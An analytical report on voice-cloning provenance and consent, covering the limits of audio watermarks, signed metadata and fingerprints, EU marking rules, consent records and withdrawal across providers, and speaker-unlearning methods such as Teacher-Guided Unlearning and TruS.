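Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again can destroy its watermark. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations, and none survived them all. The watermarks were especially weak against physical distortions such as re-recording. Moving the microphone farther from the loudspeaker adds echo and weakens the signal, and each device alters the sound differently. AudioSeal survived most of the simulated echo in Juvela's test, but that test used no real loudspeaker or microphone. If a fraud victim plays a voicemail aloud so that a relative can record it, the copy may no longer be traceable.

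A watermark is easier to remove if the attacker has the detector's weights. San Roman and colleagues found that an attacker with the weights could raise the detector's error rate by about 80% while keeping the audio quality high. Attackers without them had to damage the audio noticeably for a smaller effect. San Roman and colleagues therefore advise keeping the weights secret. But Meta has published trained weights for both AudioSeal networks, so a provider that wanted secret weights would have to train its own pair. Platforms and journalists would then have to send clips to the provider for checking.

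Watermarks can also be forged. Anyone with the published generator can add one to a genuine recording, which could make a politician's real remark look synthetic. If the forger also copies the message from another customer's watermark, the mark will point to an innocent account. A provider should confirm a watermark with other records before closing an account.

Watermarks can also interfere with the detection of faked consent recordings. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) tested a commercial deepfake detector on genuine English speech and found that adding watermarks raised its false positive rate from about 4% to 13%, probably because many of the fakes in the detector's training data were watermarked and it learned to treat a watermark as a sign of fakery. The WavMark watermark, which was probably not in that data, had no effect. A provider should therefore not watermark consent readings,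 and actors who watermark their own recordings to protect them might have more trouble passing the check.

### Signed metadata, fingerprints and logs

Under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from, the provider instead attaches a manifest, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. A manifest can hold far more than 16 bits, and the signature shows who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. A cryptographic "hard binding" ties the manifest to the exact contents of the file. However, compressing the file again breaks this link, and many platforms strip the manifest on upload.

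Version 2.4 of the standard therefore also allows "soft bindings", which let someone who has only the audio look up the lost manifest. A soft binding can be a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a set of numbers computed from the sound and stored in a registry. Fingerprints do not change the audio, and in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues they identified more of the altered clips than AudioSeal did. But each recording added to the registry increases the chance of a wrong match, so a registry with millions of entries needs a false match rate of about one in ten million per comparison, or lower.

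A provider that stores the text of each request can also transcribe a suspicious clip and search its logs for the same words, even if re-recording has destroyed the watermark. But this requires keeping what customers wrote, which may include medical or private messages, and some customers will not accept that. OpenAI, for example, lets eligible customers generate speech with its GPT-Live model under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement that rules out stored session recordings.

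| Method | What it can show | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark with a message | Which voice or consent record a clip points to | Neural codecs, re-recording, deliberate removal or forgery |
| Signed manifest | Who issued the file and what they recorded about it | The file loses its manifest or changes |
| Fingerprint | Which stored output the clip resembles | The provider did not register the output, or another recording is too similar |
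| Provider log | Who requested which words, in which voice and when | The provider has deleted the entry or never kept it |

These methods work best together. An outsider can use a watermark to identify which provider to ask, and the provider can then check the match against its log.

### Who marks speech, and what Article 50 requires

HeyGen (2026), a company that makes talking-video avatars, reports that its voice service requires verified consent from the speaker and adds an AudioSeal watermark to help detect the speech's origin. HeyGen does not say whether the watermark carries a message, so it may show only that the speech is synthetic. OpenAI tells customers to preserve any watermarks and provenance metadata in speech from its designed voices, but does not specify which it adds.

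As of November 2026, Saygili and colleagues had not added a watermark to Alania-2 but planned to. The service labels each response as AI-generated in its headers, the information a server sends with a file. The label usually disappears when a customer saves the audio and passes it on.

European law now requires more durable marking. Under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but the law does not prescribe a technique or a minimum detection rate. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed this duty until December 2, 2026 for systems on the market before August 2, but not for newer ones.

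A label in the headers alone probably would not count as robust under Article 50(2). A watermark without a message might well be enough, because the article concerns whether speech is synthetic, not whose voice it is or whether that person agreed. A provider can therefore comply and still be unable to trace a clip to a consent.

### The fields of a consent record

To make that link, the provider needs a consent record that connects the watermark to the speaker's permission:

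| Field | Example or contents |
|---|---|
| Record number and version | 20417, version 2 |
| Speaker | Name, contact details and how the provider verified them |
| Authority to consent | The speaker, a parent, an heir or a court order |
| Account holder | The clinic that asked for the voice |
| Permitted uses | Telephone appointment reminders, no advertising |
| Dates | When the permission starts and ends |
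| Evidence | The consent reading, its exact wording and language, and when it arrived |
| Check results | Voice match and spoofing scores, thresholds and software versions |
| Voices | Every clone made under this consent |
| Watermark messages | The message for each voice, and when it was in use |
| Status | Active, suspended, withdrawn or expired, with the time of each change |

The record has to be able to list several voices under one consent, because a single consent recording at OpenAI can be used for more than one voice. If the record listed only the latest voice, a clip made with an earlier one couldn't be traced to the consent.

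The provider also needs a log entry for each piece of generated speech, with the time, account, voice, watermark message and version of the consent record. Suppose a clinic receptionist hears her voice in a radio advertisement. The provider detects the watermark in the clip and reads its message, which the table links to her voice and the clinic's account. The log shows that the clinic requested the speech on May 3. Version 1 of her consent, in force that day, covered only appointment reminders, so she had not permitted the advertisement.

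If she agreed to advertising in June, the provider would have to add version 2 without overwriting version 1. Otherwise, the May advertisement would appear to have had her consent. The provider would also have to record when each status changed, because a clip may date from before a withdrawal.

Such a record could also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. San Roman and colleagues warn that governments could use watermarks to track dissidents, and companies could use them to identify whistleblowers. To protect them, a public checking tool could report only that the provider's service generated a clip. The provider would keep the account and the consent record private until the speaker proved their identity or a court ordered disclosure.

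Software that uses the voice must be able to read its status. At OpenAI, a request for a deleted or revoked voice can return a 404 ("not found") error. The same error can appear when the consent belongs to another project or when the customer lacks access to custom voices. The customer therefore cannot tell from the error alone whether the speaker has withdrawn consent, and might mistake a withdrawal for a technical fault and create the voice again.

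## Ending use of a voice after consent is withdrawn

When a speaker withdraws consent, the provider has to act on it in many places. Marking the consent record "withdrawn" does not stop the voice from being used unless the software that generates speech checks that status. Copies of the voice may also remain on several machines, in the account holder's files and in other customers' accounts.

Suppose the clinic's receptionist leaves her job and asks the provider to stop using her voice. The provider has to confirm that she is the speaker, find every voice made under her consent, block new requests and stop any speech in progress. It then deletes the recordings and everything computed from them, tells the affected customers and keeps proof of what it did. The provider can block a voice on modest evidence because blocking is quick and reversible, but it should be confident about who is asking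 before it permanently deletes anything. European law does not allow undue delay in deletion.

Providers' public documents describe only parts of this sequence:

| Provider | Who can end the voice | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | The account holder | The voice and its audio are gone, and later requests for it fail |
| OpenAI | The account holder, and probably OpenAI itself | A request for a deleted or revoked voice can return an error |
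| HeyGen | The speaker, at any time | HeyGen removes the voice |
| Microsoft | Outside users of a customer's app, at any time | The customer must remove the voice from the training data, the model and the app |
| Google Cloud | Nobody, as far as the instructions show | The instructions give no way to cancel a cloning key |

xAI is the most precise about what deletion does, but the request needs the account holder's API key, a secret code that works like a password. HeyGen gives the speaker the clearest right, without explaining how they prove who they are or how soon the voice stops working.

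### Checking who is asking

A speaker with their own account can log in and delete the voice. The provider has to identify anyone else from the information it collected when they consented, which can be limited. For example, Speechify removed the speaker's email address from the request in its new consent process without replacing it, so the company has the speaker's name and voice but no contact details unless it gets them some other way.

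The provider can ask the person withdrawing consent to read a new phrase, such as "I withdraw my consent for the clinic's voice" followed by a few random words, and compare that reading with the original consent recording. This also keeps withdrawing consent about as easy as giving it, as European law requires.

Some requests to withdraw consent will come from impostors. A rival studio might want to disrupt a game's production, or a former partner might want to hurt someone who has ALS and speaks through a clone of their old voice. If the provider deleted that clone and the family had lost the videos it was made from, the patient could not replace it.

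A voice match alone rarely stops an impostor who has a clone of the speaker's voice. Suppose 1,000 people ask to withdraw consent and 50 of them are impostors using cloned speech. At the rates Micheletto and colleagues measured, a voice match would reject about 10 of the 950 real speakers and accept 47 of the 50 impostors. Adding spoofing detection would catch some of the 47 but also reject more real speakers.

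When a provider receives a request to withdraw consent, pausing the voice first and deleting it later is safer, because a speaker who never made the request can undo the pause. After pausing the voice, the provider writes to the speaker using the contact details in the consent record, never those in the request, and allows perhaps a week for a reply. Even a week's pause could be serious for someone who depends on a clone to speak, so the provider should reach that person before pausing the voice.

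### When the account holder objects

The receptionist has no account, and the clinic that does may not want to lose her cloned voice. At xAI, someone with the clinic's API key would have to send the deletion request. Microsoft automatically deletes custom voices made with its trial version within 90 days. A speaker who wants the voice deleted sooner can use Microsoft's portal or, according to Microsoft, contact "their enterprise".

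Microsoft's code of conduct requires customers that offer voice cloning to people outside their organization to give those people a "reasonable and straightforward process" for removing their voices. This rule would not help a clinic's receptionist, who is an employee rather than an outside user.

An account holder might object that a withdrawal request is fake, which the provider can investigate, or that it paid for a two-year license. Where the law lets speakers withdraw consent at any time, the account holder may have a claim for money, but that does not entitle it to keep generating speech based on the speaker's consent. Elsewhere, a fixed-term license may bind the speaker. The provider cannot settle every contract dispute, so it should tell both parties at the start what it will do if they disagree.

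Pausing the voice during a dispute is usually better. The clinic can switch its telephone line to a built-in voice for a few days, but nobody can take back calls already made in the receptionist's voice. A game studio with a release next week has no such substitute, which is a good reason to settle the matter in advance in its contract with the actor.

The pause should block downloads as well as speech generation. At xAI, for example, a clinic that learned of the withdrawal before the voice disappeared could download the reference recording and use it to make another clone, either at xAI or with another provider. To recognize the voice if someone uploaded it again, the provider would have to keep a speaker embedding, which conflicts with complete deletion.

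### Finding every voice under one consent

OpenAI allows several voices under one consent recording, so ending one voice may leave others working. The list described in OpenAI's *List voice consents* gives each consent's ID, creation date and language. MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::audio-voices*, documentation for software that connects to OpenAI's API, gives an example of a newly created voice that has an ID, a name and a date but no consent ID. OpenAI may well keep an internal record of which consent each voice depends on, but an account holder who kept no notes could struggle to tell.

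Deleting the consent may not stop the voices created under it from working. OpenAI's *Delete voice consent* describes the operation only as deleting the consent recording, and the reply confirms only that deletion. An account holder should therefore assume that the voices still work and end each one separately. Deleting the consent first is also risky because it destroys the best evidence that earlier speech was authorized.

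Other customers' accounts may also contain clones of the same person's voice. An actor who withdraws consent from one studio may want to keep working with another, so the provider has to ask which uses the withdrawal covers. If the records are incomplete, the provider can search for similar voices. Searching a large collection will produce some false matches, so a reviewer should check the results against the consent records before the provider pauses anyone's voice.

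### Blocking requests and stopping speech in progress

The service should check a voice's status every time it looks up the voice, whether the request comes from a website, an API or a scheduled job. Checking only at the start of a conversation would miss a withdrawal made during it. OpenAI fixes the voice when a session begins, and a customer who wants a different one must start a new session. OpenAI documents the error for a deleted voice but not whether deletion ends an open session. A provider can close such sessions itself or check the voice's status before each reply.

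Speech may also be waiting in a queue. Alania-2 works up to two chunks ahead of what the listener is hearing. According to Saygili and colleagues, it rejects any chunk longer than 2 seconds plus 0.11 seconds per character, which is 17.4 seconds for a full chunk of 140 characters. About 35 seconds of speech could therefore be ready to play when a withdrawal arrives. The provider should discard this queue, but it is reasonable to let the current sentence finish before a built-in voice takes over, because interrupting while a caller is being told a medicine dose would be dangerous.

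When a speaker withdraws consent, the provider also needs to cancel any training run in progress. Alania-2 takes three to four and a half minutes to make a fine-tuned clone. If the speaker withdraws during that time and the provider deletes only the existing copies, the run could finish and save a new one. *Delete Custom Voice*, from another speech company, Typecast, explains that the service cancels the run if a customer deletes a fine-tuned clone that is still training.

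### Canceling a key that the customer holds

Google Cloud's design makes revocation harder because the customer keeps the cloning key and sends it with every request. A Google Cloud guide also tells customers to copy the key into the settings of a conversational agent, and deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

Google could still refuse a key, since every request reaches its servers. Without keeping the voice itself, it could store a hash, a short string computed from the key's text, and reject any request whose key has the same hash. But a customer can make up to 10 keys a minute with no limit on the total, so Google would need to hash each key at creation and link it to the speaker's consent. The keys would also need protection against tampering, because changing one character would change the hash.

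A more reliable design would put a consent number in each key and protect it with a digital signature. The service would check the signature and look up the consent before generating speech. A single change to the consent record would then disable every key made under it, on every device. Keys that expired after a day would also work, although a withdrawn voice could stay in use until the next renewal. Google Cloud does not document either arrangement, so a speaker may have to rely on the customer to stop using the voice.

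### Deleting recordings, weights and caches

Blocking a voice makes it unavailable, but its data remain. Saygili and colleagues describe how Alania-2 stores and loads fine-tuned clones, though not how it removes them after a withdrawal. The risks in this table are therefore inferences from the design, not observed failures:

| Part of the system | What it does | Inferred risk after a withdrawal |
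|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | Holds up to eight adapters ready for use | A loaded adapter keeps working after the provider deletes its file |
| Main memory and local disk | Keep copies of adapters after their first use | The engine reloads the voice from a local copy |
| Computation cache | Stores intermediate results for reuse | Data computed from the speaker's recording remain |
| Fallback | Uses the instant clone if an adapter is broken | The speaker's voice continues in another form |

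The fallback is the most worrying of these for a speaker. It keeps a customer's service running during a technical fault. If a provider removed only the adapter, the engine might treat the missing file as a fault and switch to the instant clone of the same person. That clone is less accurate, but many listeners would still recognize the voice. The engine therefore needs to check whether a voice has been revoked, and if so refuse the request before it looks for an alternative.

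PatientDesk AI deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training, but the fallback to an instant clone needs a reference recording. Either the service keeps a separate reference recording for longer, or the fallback eventually stops working. If the service keeps one, it must also delete that recording when consent is withdrawn.

The computation cache is a smaller risk. Blocks left in it cannot easily produce speech without a matching request, but they still contain data derived from the speaker's voice. The engine reuses blocks when two requests begin with the same reference and text. At first it did not distinguish a fine-tuned voice from the plain model, and in one test a fine-tuned voice reused 8 of 9 blocks that the plain model had computed. All three recordings in that test differed from those made with an empty cache. PatientDesk AI fixed this by adding the adapter's name and a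 fingerprint of its weights to each block's label.

The provider should block requests for the voice, delete the master copy of its adapter, and only then clear the local copies. If it cleared the local copies first, a request that got past the block could make a machine fetch the adapter from storage again. A machine that was offline during the deletion has to check the list of revoked voices before it accepts work, and the provider must apply the same list after restoring an old backup.

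Other systems create other kinds of copies. Soniox's *Delete voice* page also lists a "recompute" function that prepares an existing voice for newly released models. One voice may have several prepared versions, and an automatic upgrade could recreate a withdrawn voice unless it first checks whether consent has been withdrawn. HeyGen's model uses a selected clip, called an anchor, to keep the voice and room sound consistent throughout a long script. The anchor can be generated speech in the speaker's voice. HeyGen says it has deletion controls for reference recordings, cached voices and material used in evaluations, but gives no time limits.

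Deleting a voice does not always erase its data. Typecast describes its deletion as a soft delete, which in software usually means that the system hides an item but keeps its data, at least for a time. That would help the victim of a false withdrawal recover a voice, but the provider must eventually erase the data to meet a genuine request.

Microsoft may keep its own copy of a customer's voice model "for as long as necessary" to protect the security and integrity of its services. It also keeps the spoken consent statement. Both could help Microsoft investigate a suspicious clip after the customer has deleted the voice. But a log and a watermark message would often be enough for that, without keeping a working voice model. The speaker also has no fixed date by which the model will be deleted.

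If a provider also used the recordings to train a model shared by all users, deleting these files does not remove the recordings' effect on its weights.

### Notice periods for shared voices

Speakers can offer fine-tuned clones of their voices to other customers for payment through ElevenLabs' Voice Library. A speaker may choose a notice period, which lets existing users keep using the voice for a set time after the speaker stops sharing it. ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?* gives a minimum of three months and a maximum of two years. Speakers earn more if they choose a longer period. If there is no notice period, everyone who saved the voice loses access as soon as the speaker stops sharing it.

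For example, suppose an actor with six months' notice stops sharing her voice on March 1. The voice disappears from the library at once, so no new customer can add it, but a studio that has already saved it can generate speech until about September 1. ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) also lets the studio keep using anything it generated before that date. The actor may lengthen the notice period but not shorten it. She also can't avoid it by deleting the clone, because *How do I delete a voice I've shared with the Voice Library?* tells owners to wait until the notice period ends.

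Customers have a legitimate interest in this arrangement, since a publisher would hesitate to start an audiobook with a voice that could be withdrawn halfway through. But the terms also give the studio a reason to generate as much speech as possible in August, including lines for projects it has not started. A fairer rule might allow existing projects to be finished but prohibit new ones.

The notice period is a commercial choice, not a technical limit, since ElevenLabs reserves the right to remove any shared voice at any time without notice. The addendum also leaves rights under data protection law intact, so a European speaker could argue that they may withdraw immediately, whatever notice period they chose. The addendum does not explain how ElevenLabs would handle such a request. Sharing by private link avoids the problem, because ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?* mentions notice periods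 only for voices in the public library.

ElevenLabs notifies affected users well, both by email and in the app. API customers can check when the voice will stop working in the `disable_at_unix` field, and can set up a webhook that automatically messages their own server when a voice is removed. A provider could use the same channels for an immediate withdrawal. The provider should say that consent has ended, so that nobody mistakes the removal for a fault and recreates the voice, but it need not give the speaker's reasons.

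### Keeping proof without keeping the voice

The provider should record when the request arrived, how it verified the speaker, which voices it found, and when it blocked and deleted each one. It should also log the notices it sent and any copies it could not reach. The speaker should get a receipt with the main dates and any remaining exceptions, such as a notice period. If a studio can use an actor's voice for another six months, for example, a receipt that says "Your voice has been deleted" would mislead the actor.

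The old consent recording is useful evidence, but it is also a sample of the speaker's voice. Google Cloud's consent statement can last up to 10 seconds, the same limit it sets for the reference recording used to clone the voice. A provider that keeps a consent recording for possible legal claims should store it where the cloning system cannot read it and set a date for deleting it.

Deletion is easier to check for adapters, because the provider can keep a fingerprint of the weights after deleting them. PatientDesk AI already computes one for its cache. A provider could search every machine for a file with the same fingerprint and keep the result as proof. The search would find exact copies but not an adapter retrained on the same recordings.

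### Audio that has already left the service

Providers can remove audio they still host but can't recall a file from a listener's phone. Microsoft, for instance, stores the output of long scheduled jobs until someone deletes it. Contracts mainly determine what customers may do with files they have downloaded. Under ACE Studio's *Voice Library Addendum*, which has much the same rule as ElevenLabs, speech generated before the notice period ends continues to exist afterwards.

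Such a rule can be too broad, as the clinic example shows. The clinic might have downloaded "Your appointment is tomorrow" once and played that recording to every patient since. The receptionist's withdrawal would stop the clinic from generating new speech, but patients could hear the old recording for years. Contracts should treat such recordings differently from a finished audiobook, for example by requiring the clinic to replace stored telephone messages within 30 days and confirm the replacement. For advertising, a contract could let the current campaign finish but forbid any repeat.

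Contracts can also limit copies before a dispute begins. Equity New Zealand's *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025), a template for performers, forbids the other party to license, sell or transfer the original recordings without the actor's written permission. It also bars agreements to use the voice for AI without the actor's knowledge and consent. A studio that follows these terms will have fewer recipients to contact after a withdrawal. However, the contract does not bind someone who obtains a leaked file, so the actor would have to rely on publicity or privacy law.

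An agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Narrativ, a company that connects performers with advertisers, has a stronger clause. WizCase's *New Agreement Gives Actors Control Over AI Voice Replication* reports that when a performer leaves the platform, Narrativ must delete the voice replica and the associated recordings. Deleting them prevents Narrativ from using them in new advertisements, but a performer would still need separate terms for advertisements already on the air.

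### Voices made under older, weaker checks

A speaker can withdraw consent only if they gave it in the first place. When Speechify tightened its rules, it kept existing clones active. Some of the speakers may not know that these clones exist, so nobody can expect them to withdraw.

The old records contain an email address, which Speechify could use to ask each speaker for a new reading. But the account holder typed the address and may have entered their own, so an email reply should not be enough to keep a voice active. The speaker should record a new phrase, and the service should compare the recording with the original voice sample. If nobody responds by a deadline, a provider that relies on consent should pause the voice, since a lack of response is not consent. It should not delete the voice immediately, because the speaker may be ill or have changed email address.

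By contrast, when Uberduck, another voice generation service, changed its hosting policy, it removed user-contributed voices from its public collection but let their creators keep private access. As a result, fewer people can use an unauthorized clone, but the person who made it still can.

If someone says that a clone from the old system copies their voice, and their live reading matches it, the provider should also pause the voice and ask the account holder for better evidence of consent, because the existing record is only a typed name and email address. Otherwise, a speaker who never consented could find it harder to stop a clone than one who did.

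## Removing a speaker from the model

Deleting a speaker's recordings and fine-tuned clone does not change the model that all the provider's customers share. That model can still make an instant clone of the speaker from any new recording, even if it was never trained on the speaker's voice. Speaker unlearning methods change the shared model, or its internal activity during use, to stop it from reproducing a given speaker's voice.

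### Erasing recordings and preventing imitation

The word "unlearning" covers two aims. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls them removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's weights, and suppression, which stops a trained model from producing certain outputs. It warns that treating them as interchangeable causes confusion about which legal duties a method can meet. A narrator who objects that a company trained a model on her audiobooks wants removal. The clinic's receptionist wants nobody to generate speech in her voice, so she needs suppression, whether or not the model was trained on her recordings.

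To test removal, researchers check whether a model still carries traces of the data. Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* with a speech recognizer trained on 100 people, five of whom they tried to remove. A classifier predicted from the recognizer's internal activity whether each speaker had been in the training data. Its score for the five fell from 60.1% before removal to 52.6% after, where about 50% is chance. The score was 52.7% for a recognizer that had never been trained on their recordings. The recognizer could still transcribe the five speakers after removal, though its word error rate for them rose from 8.90% to 9.55%. By this test the removal worked, but a recognizer does not generate speech, so the result does not show whether removal would prevent a voice-cloning model from imitating someone.

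Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, found that removing someone's recordings from a cloning model's training data does almost nothing to stop the model from imitating them. They trained VoiceBox, a model designed at Meta, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 people. They then chose ten of these people, with an average of 20 minutes of speech each, and retrained the model from scratch without their recordings. This method, called exact unlearning, is the strictest form of removal because the new model never receives the recordings. The average similarity between the ten speakers and their clones fell only from 0.708 to 0.687.

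The ten speakers had supplied less than 0.01% of the training audio, and the model retrained without it could still clone them, as it could any other speaker it had not been trained on. The same embedding network gave two genuine recordings of one person an average similarity score of 0.66, and recordings of two different people 0.09. The retrained model's clones therefore matched the removed speakers about as well as one genuine recording of a person usually matches another.

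Removal can still be worthwhile for a speaker who objects to their recordings being used as training data. A provider that retrains its model regularly can leave the recordings out of the next round at little extra cost. But the provider should not tell the speaker that the model can no longer produce their voice.

### How Teacher-Guided Unlearning works

Kim and colleagues therefore developed two methods of suppression. The better one, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, depends on how VoiceBox generates speech. In training, VoiceBox receives a transcript and a partly masked recording, and it has to fill in the masked part. It starts from random noise and moves toward speech in small steps. At each step the network predicts v, the direction in which the sound should change, and training reduces the difference between v and the correct direction, u. To clone a voice, a user supplies the reference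 recording as the unmasked part, and the model continues in the same voice. Without a reference recording, VoiceBox still speaks the text, but the voice depends on the starting noise.

The method starts with two identical copies of the model, a teacher that never changes and a student that is trained to forget certain speakers. For each recording of a speaker to be forgotten, the teacher receives only the transcript and generates speech in a random voice. The student receives both the transcript and the recording, and is trained to match the teacher's output. It learns to ignore that speaker's recordings and produce a random voice, as if it had no reference. For all other speakers, the student continues ordinary training, in which the target is the speaker's own voice.

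In simplified notation, the training reduces this loss:

L_forget = average of ‖u(x̄) − v(x_f, y)‖²

L_others = average of ‖u(x_r) − v(x_r, y)‖²

L = 0.2 × L_others + 0.8 × L_forget

Here y is the transcript, x_f is the forgotten speaker's recording, x̄ is the teacher's speech in a random voice, and x_r is a recording of someone else. Both averages cover only the masked part. The first two lines both use the ordinary training loss, but the target is another voice for forgotten speakers and the original voice for everyone else. Forgotten speakers supply about a fifth of the training samples, which may be why their loss has the larger weight.

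The target has to vary because a user could undo a fixed change. For example, if the model always raised a forgotten speaker's pitch by the same amount, anyone could lower it and recover the voice.

The teacher supplies the student with a target that has the same words, at the same moments, in a different voice, because matching recordings of two people rarely exist. The other method, Sample-Guided Unlearning, doesn't need matching recordings. It joins a recording of the forgotten speaker to a recording of someone else, masks all of the second recording, and trains the model to fill it in with the second person's real speech. The model can then use sound from only one side of the masked section, whereas VoiceBox normally uses both.

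### What the first experiments found

Kim and colleagues compared both methods with exact unlearning and three others. Fine-tuning continues training on the speakers who remain. The negative gradient method reverses the usual training step for forgotten speakers, so the model gets worse at reproducing them. The divergence method pushes the model's output for forgotten speakers away from the original model's output and keeps its output for other speakers close to the original.

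| Method | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, others | Word error rate, forgotten speakers | Word error rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Exact unlearning | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Divergence | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
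| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Teacher-Guided Unlearning reduced the similarity score for the ten forgotten speakers to 0.169, which is within the normal range for two different people, and reduced similarity for the other speakers by less than 3%. Sample-Guided Unlearning reduced similarity for the other speakers by about 19%. The negative gradient method made cloning worse for every speaker.

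The divergence method would pass a test that measured only similarity. Its clones scored 0.179 for similarity because the model mostly produced unintelligible output when given a forgotten speaker's recording, and noise does not resemble anyone's voice. A tester therefore needs to measure word errors as well.

Twenty-five listeners confirmed the main result. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how closely clones resembled forgotten speakers at 4.44 for the original model and 1.28 after Teacher-Guided Unlearning. They also rated the quality of the speech for forgotten speakers about half a point worse on a scale from −3 to 3.

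Removing a speaker might also make the model worse at cloning people who sound similar. Kim and colleagues tested this with recordings of other people whose voices scored above 0.40 for similarity to a removed speaker. The model could still clone these people, with a similarity score of 0.622 compared with 0.637 before the removal. With Sample-Guided Unlearning, the score fell to 0.411, so a provider that used it could honor one person's request but make the model worse at cloning a sibling who still wants a clone.

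### Measuring randomness

Kim and colleagues also wanted the replacement voices to be unpredictable, and proposed a measure called spk-ZRF, short for speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting. For each test sentence, the unlearned model speaks with a forgotten speaker's recording as its reference, and the original model speaks with no reference, in a random voice. An embedding network computes a speaker embedding for each result. A softmax function then turns each embedding into positive numbers that add up to 1, called P for the unlearned model and Q for the random voice. The measure compares the two:

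M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD = ½ × KL(P ‖ M) + ½ × KL(Q ‖ M)

spk-ZRF = 1 − average JSD

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) over all the numbers. It is 0 when P and M are identical and grows as they diverge. A spk-ZRF of 1 would mean that each voice from the unlearned model had the same distribution as the random voice it is compared with.

For forgotten speakers, the original model scored 0.846, the divergence method 0.810 and Teacher-Guided Unlearning 0.871. The divergence method's lower score correctly reflects its failure, but the scale is hard to interpret because the original model scored 0.846 despite cloning these speakers almost perfectly.

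The spk-ZRF score also does not compare the unlearned model's voices with each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that each embedding has only two numbers, and that random voices give (0.8, 0.2) half the time and (0.2, 0.8) the other half. A model whose voices are just as random would score about 0.90, while a model that always used the in-between voice (0.5, 0.5) would score about 0.95. A high spk-ZRF therefore does not prove that the voices vary. Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that they do in a plot of the embeddings, where voices generated for different forgotten speakers are mixed together. A more direct test would generate several sentences from one forgotten speaker's recording and compare the resulting voices.

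### Steering the voice during generation

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) introduced TruS, a method that needs no training. TruS changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers while it generates speech, and leaves the weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues built it for F5-TTS, an open cloning model that has 22 layers and was trained on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech (*F5-TTS*, 2024).

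To prepare, the provider runs recordings of 30 other people through the model, one recording each, and averages their activations at every layer and generation step. This average, P, represents no one in particular. When someone opts out, the provider runs one recording of them through the model in the same way, which gives the activations X. The direction from the average to the speaker, scaled to a length of 1, is the steering vector:

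S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

During generation, TruS subtracts the part of the activations that lies along this direction:

X_new = X − α × (X · S) × S

Setting α = 1 would remove that part exactly. Lee and colleagues use 1.2, which leaves a small component in the opposite direction. For example, if X is (3, 4) and P is (3, 0), then S is (0, 1) and X · S is 4. The new activations are (3, 4 − 1.2 × 4), or (3, −0.8). The first number, which the speaker shares with the average, stays the same.

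TruS changes only some layers, because changing every layer causes more word errors. To choose them, it measures the cosine similarity between X and P at each layer and step, then averages it over the steps. It selects the layers whose average is less than one standard deviation above the mean for all layers. Within those layers, it changes only the steps where the speaker differs from P more than usual for that layer.

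Lee and colleagues tested ten speakers from the model's training data and ten others:

| Opted-out speakers | Similarity before | Similarity with TruS | Word error rate before | Word error rate with TruS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
| Not in the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |

Similarity fell by about 27% in both groups. For speakers outside the training data, word errors rose by about 60%, though the speech remained easy to understand. Clones of other speakers did not change, because TruS acts only on speakers who have opted out.

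The results depend on how many people are in the average. Speakers in the training data scored 0.535 with 10 people and 0.525 with 50. Lee and colleagues chose 30 partly because it gave the best score for those same speakers, so 0.477 may be a little optimistic for new speakers.

A test on emotional speech suggests that TruS preserves emotion. The emotional similarity between the reference and the output fell only from 0.732 to 0.723. But F5-TTS had cloned these ten speakers poorly even before TruS was applied, with a speaker similarity of 0.217, so there was little identity to remove.

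### Why the published results disagree

Lee and colleagues also ran the two earlier methods on F5-TTS. Teacher-Guided Unlearning took 430 hours of training on two graphics processors. It lowered the similarity for forgotten speakers only to 0.510, and for everyone else from 0.678 to 0.549. On these figures, TruS is better in every respect. Yet Kim and colleagues had reported that Teacher-Guided Unlearning reached 0.169 for forgotten speakers with hardly any harm to others.

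The scores may not be on the same scale. Kim and colleagues computed embeddings with a network based on WavLM, a large pretrained speech model, while Lee and colleagues cite ECAPA-TDNN, a different design. The two networks could still be closely related, since developers often put an ECAPA-TDNN on top of WavLM, but Lee and colleagues do not say whether they did this. *F5-TTS*, which used a WavLM-based network, reports 0.66 for the unmodified model on a similar set of recordings. Lee and colleagues' score of 0.678 is close to that, which is consistent with a related network but does not establish one.

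Even if the networks were identical, the cloning models, speakers and recordings differed, so Teacher-Guided Unlearning's similarity score of 0.169 does not establish that it beats TruS, which scored 0.477. Lee and colleagues also do not report how two different people score on their network, so it is unclear whether 0.477 counts as a different person's voice. The changes within each study are more informative. Teacher-Guided Unlearning cut similarity for forgotten speakers by 76% on VoiceBox and by 22% on F5-TTS, a gap too large to explain easily by a difference in scale.

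A test on another model suggests that the method does not transfer well. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) adapted it to StyleTTS2 and retrained only the part that controls speaking style. For one forgotten speaker, similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.77. Their embedding network gives high scores even to different speakers, and speech in another person's voice scored 0.63. The method therefore closed about 44% of the gap between a normal clone and a different person, compared with about 87% on VoiceBox.

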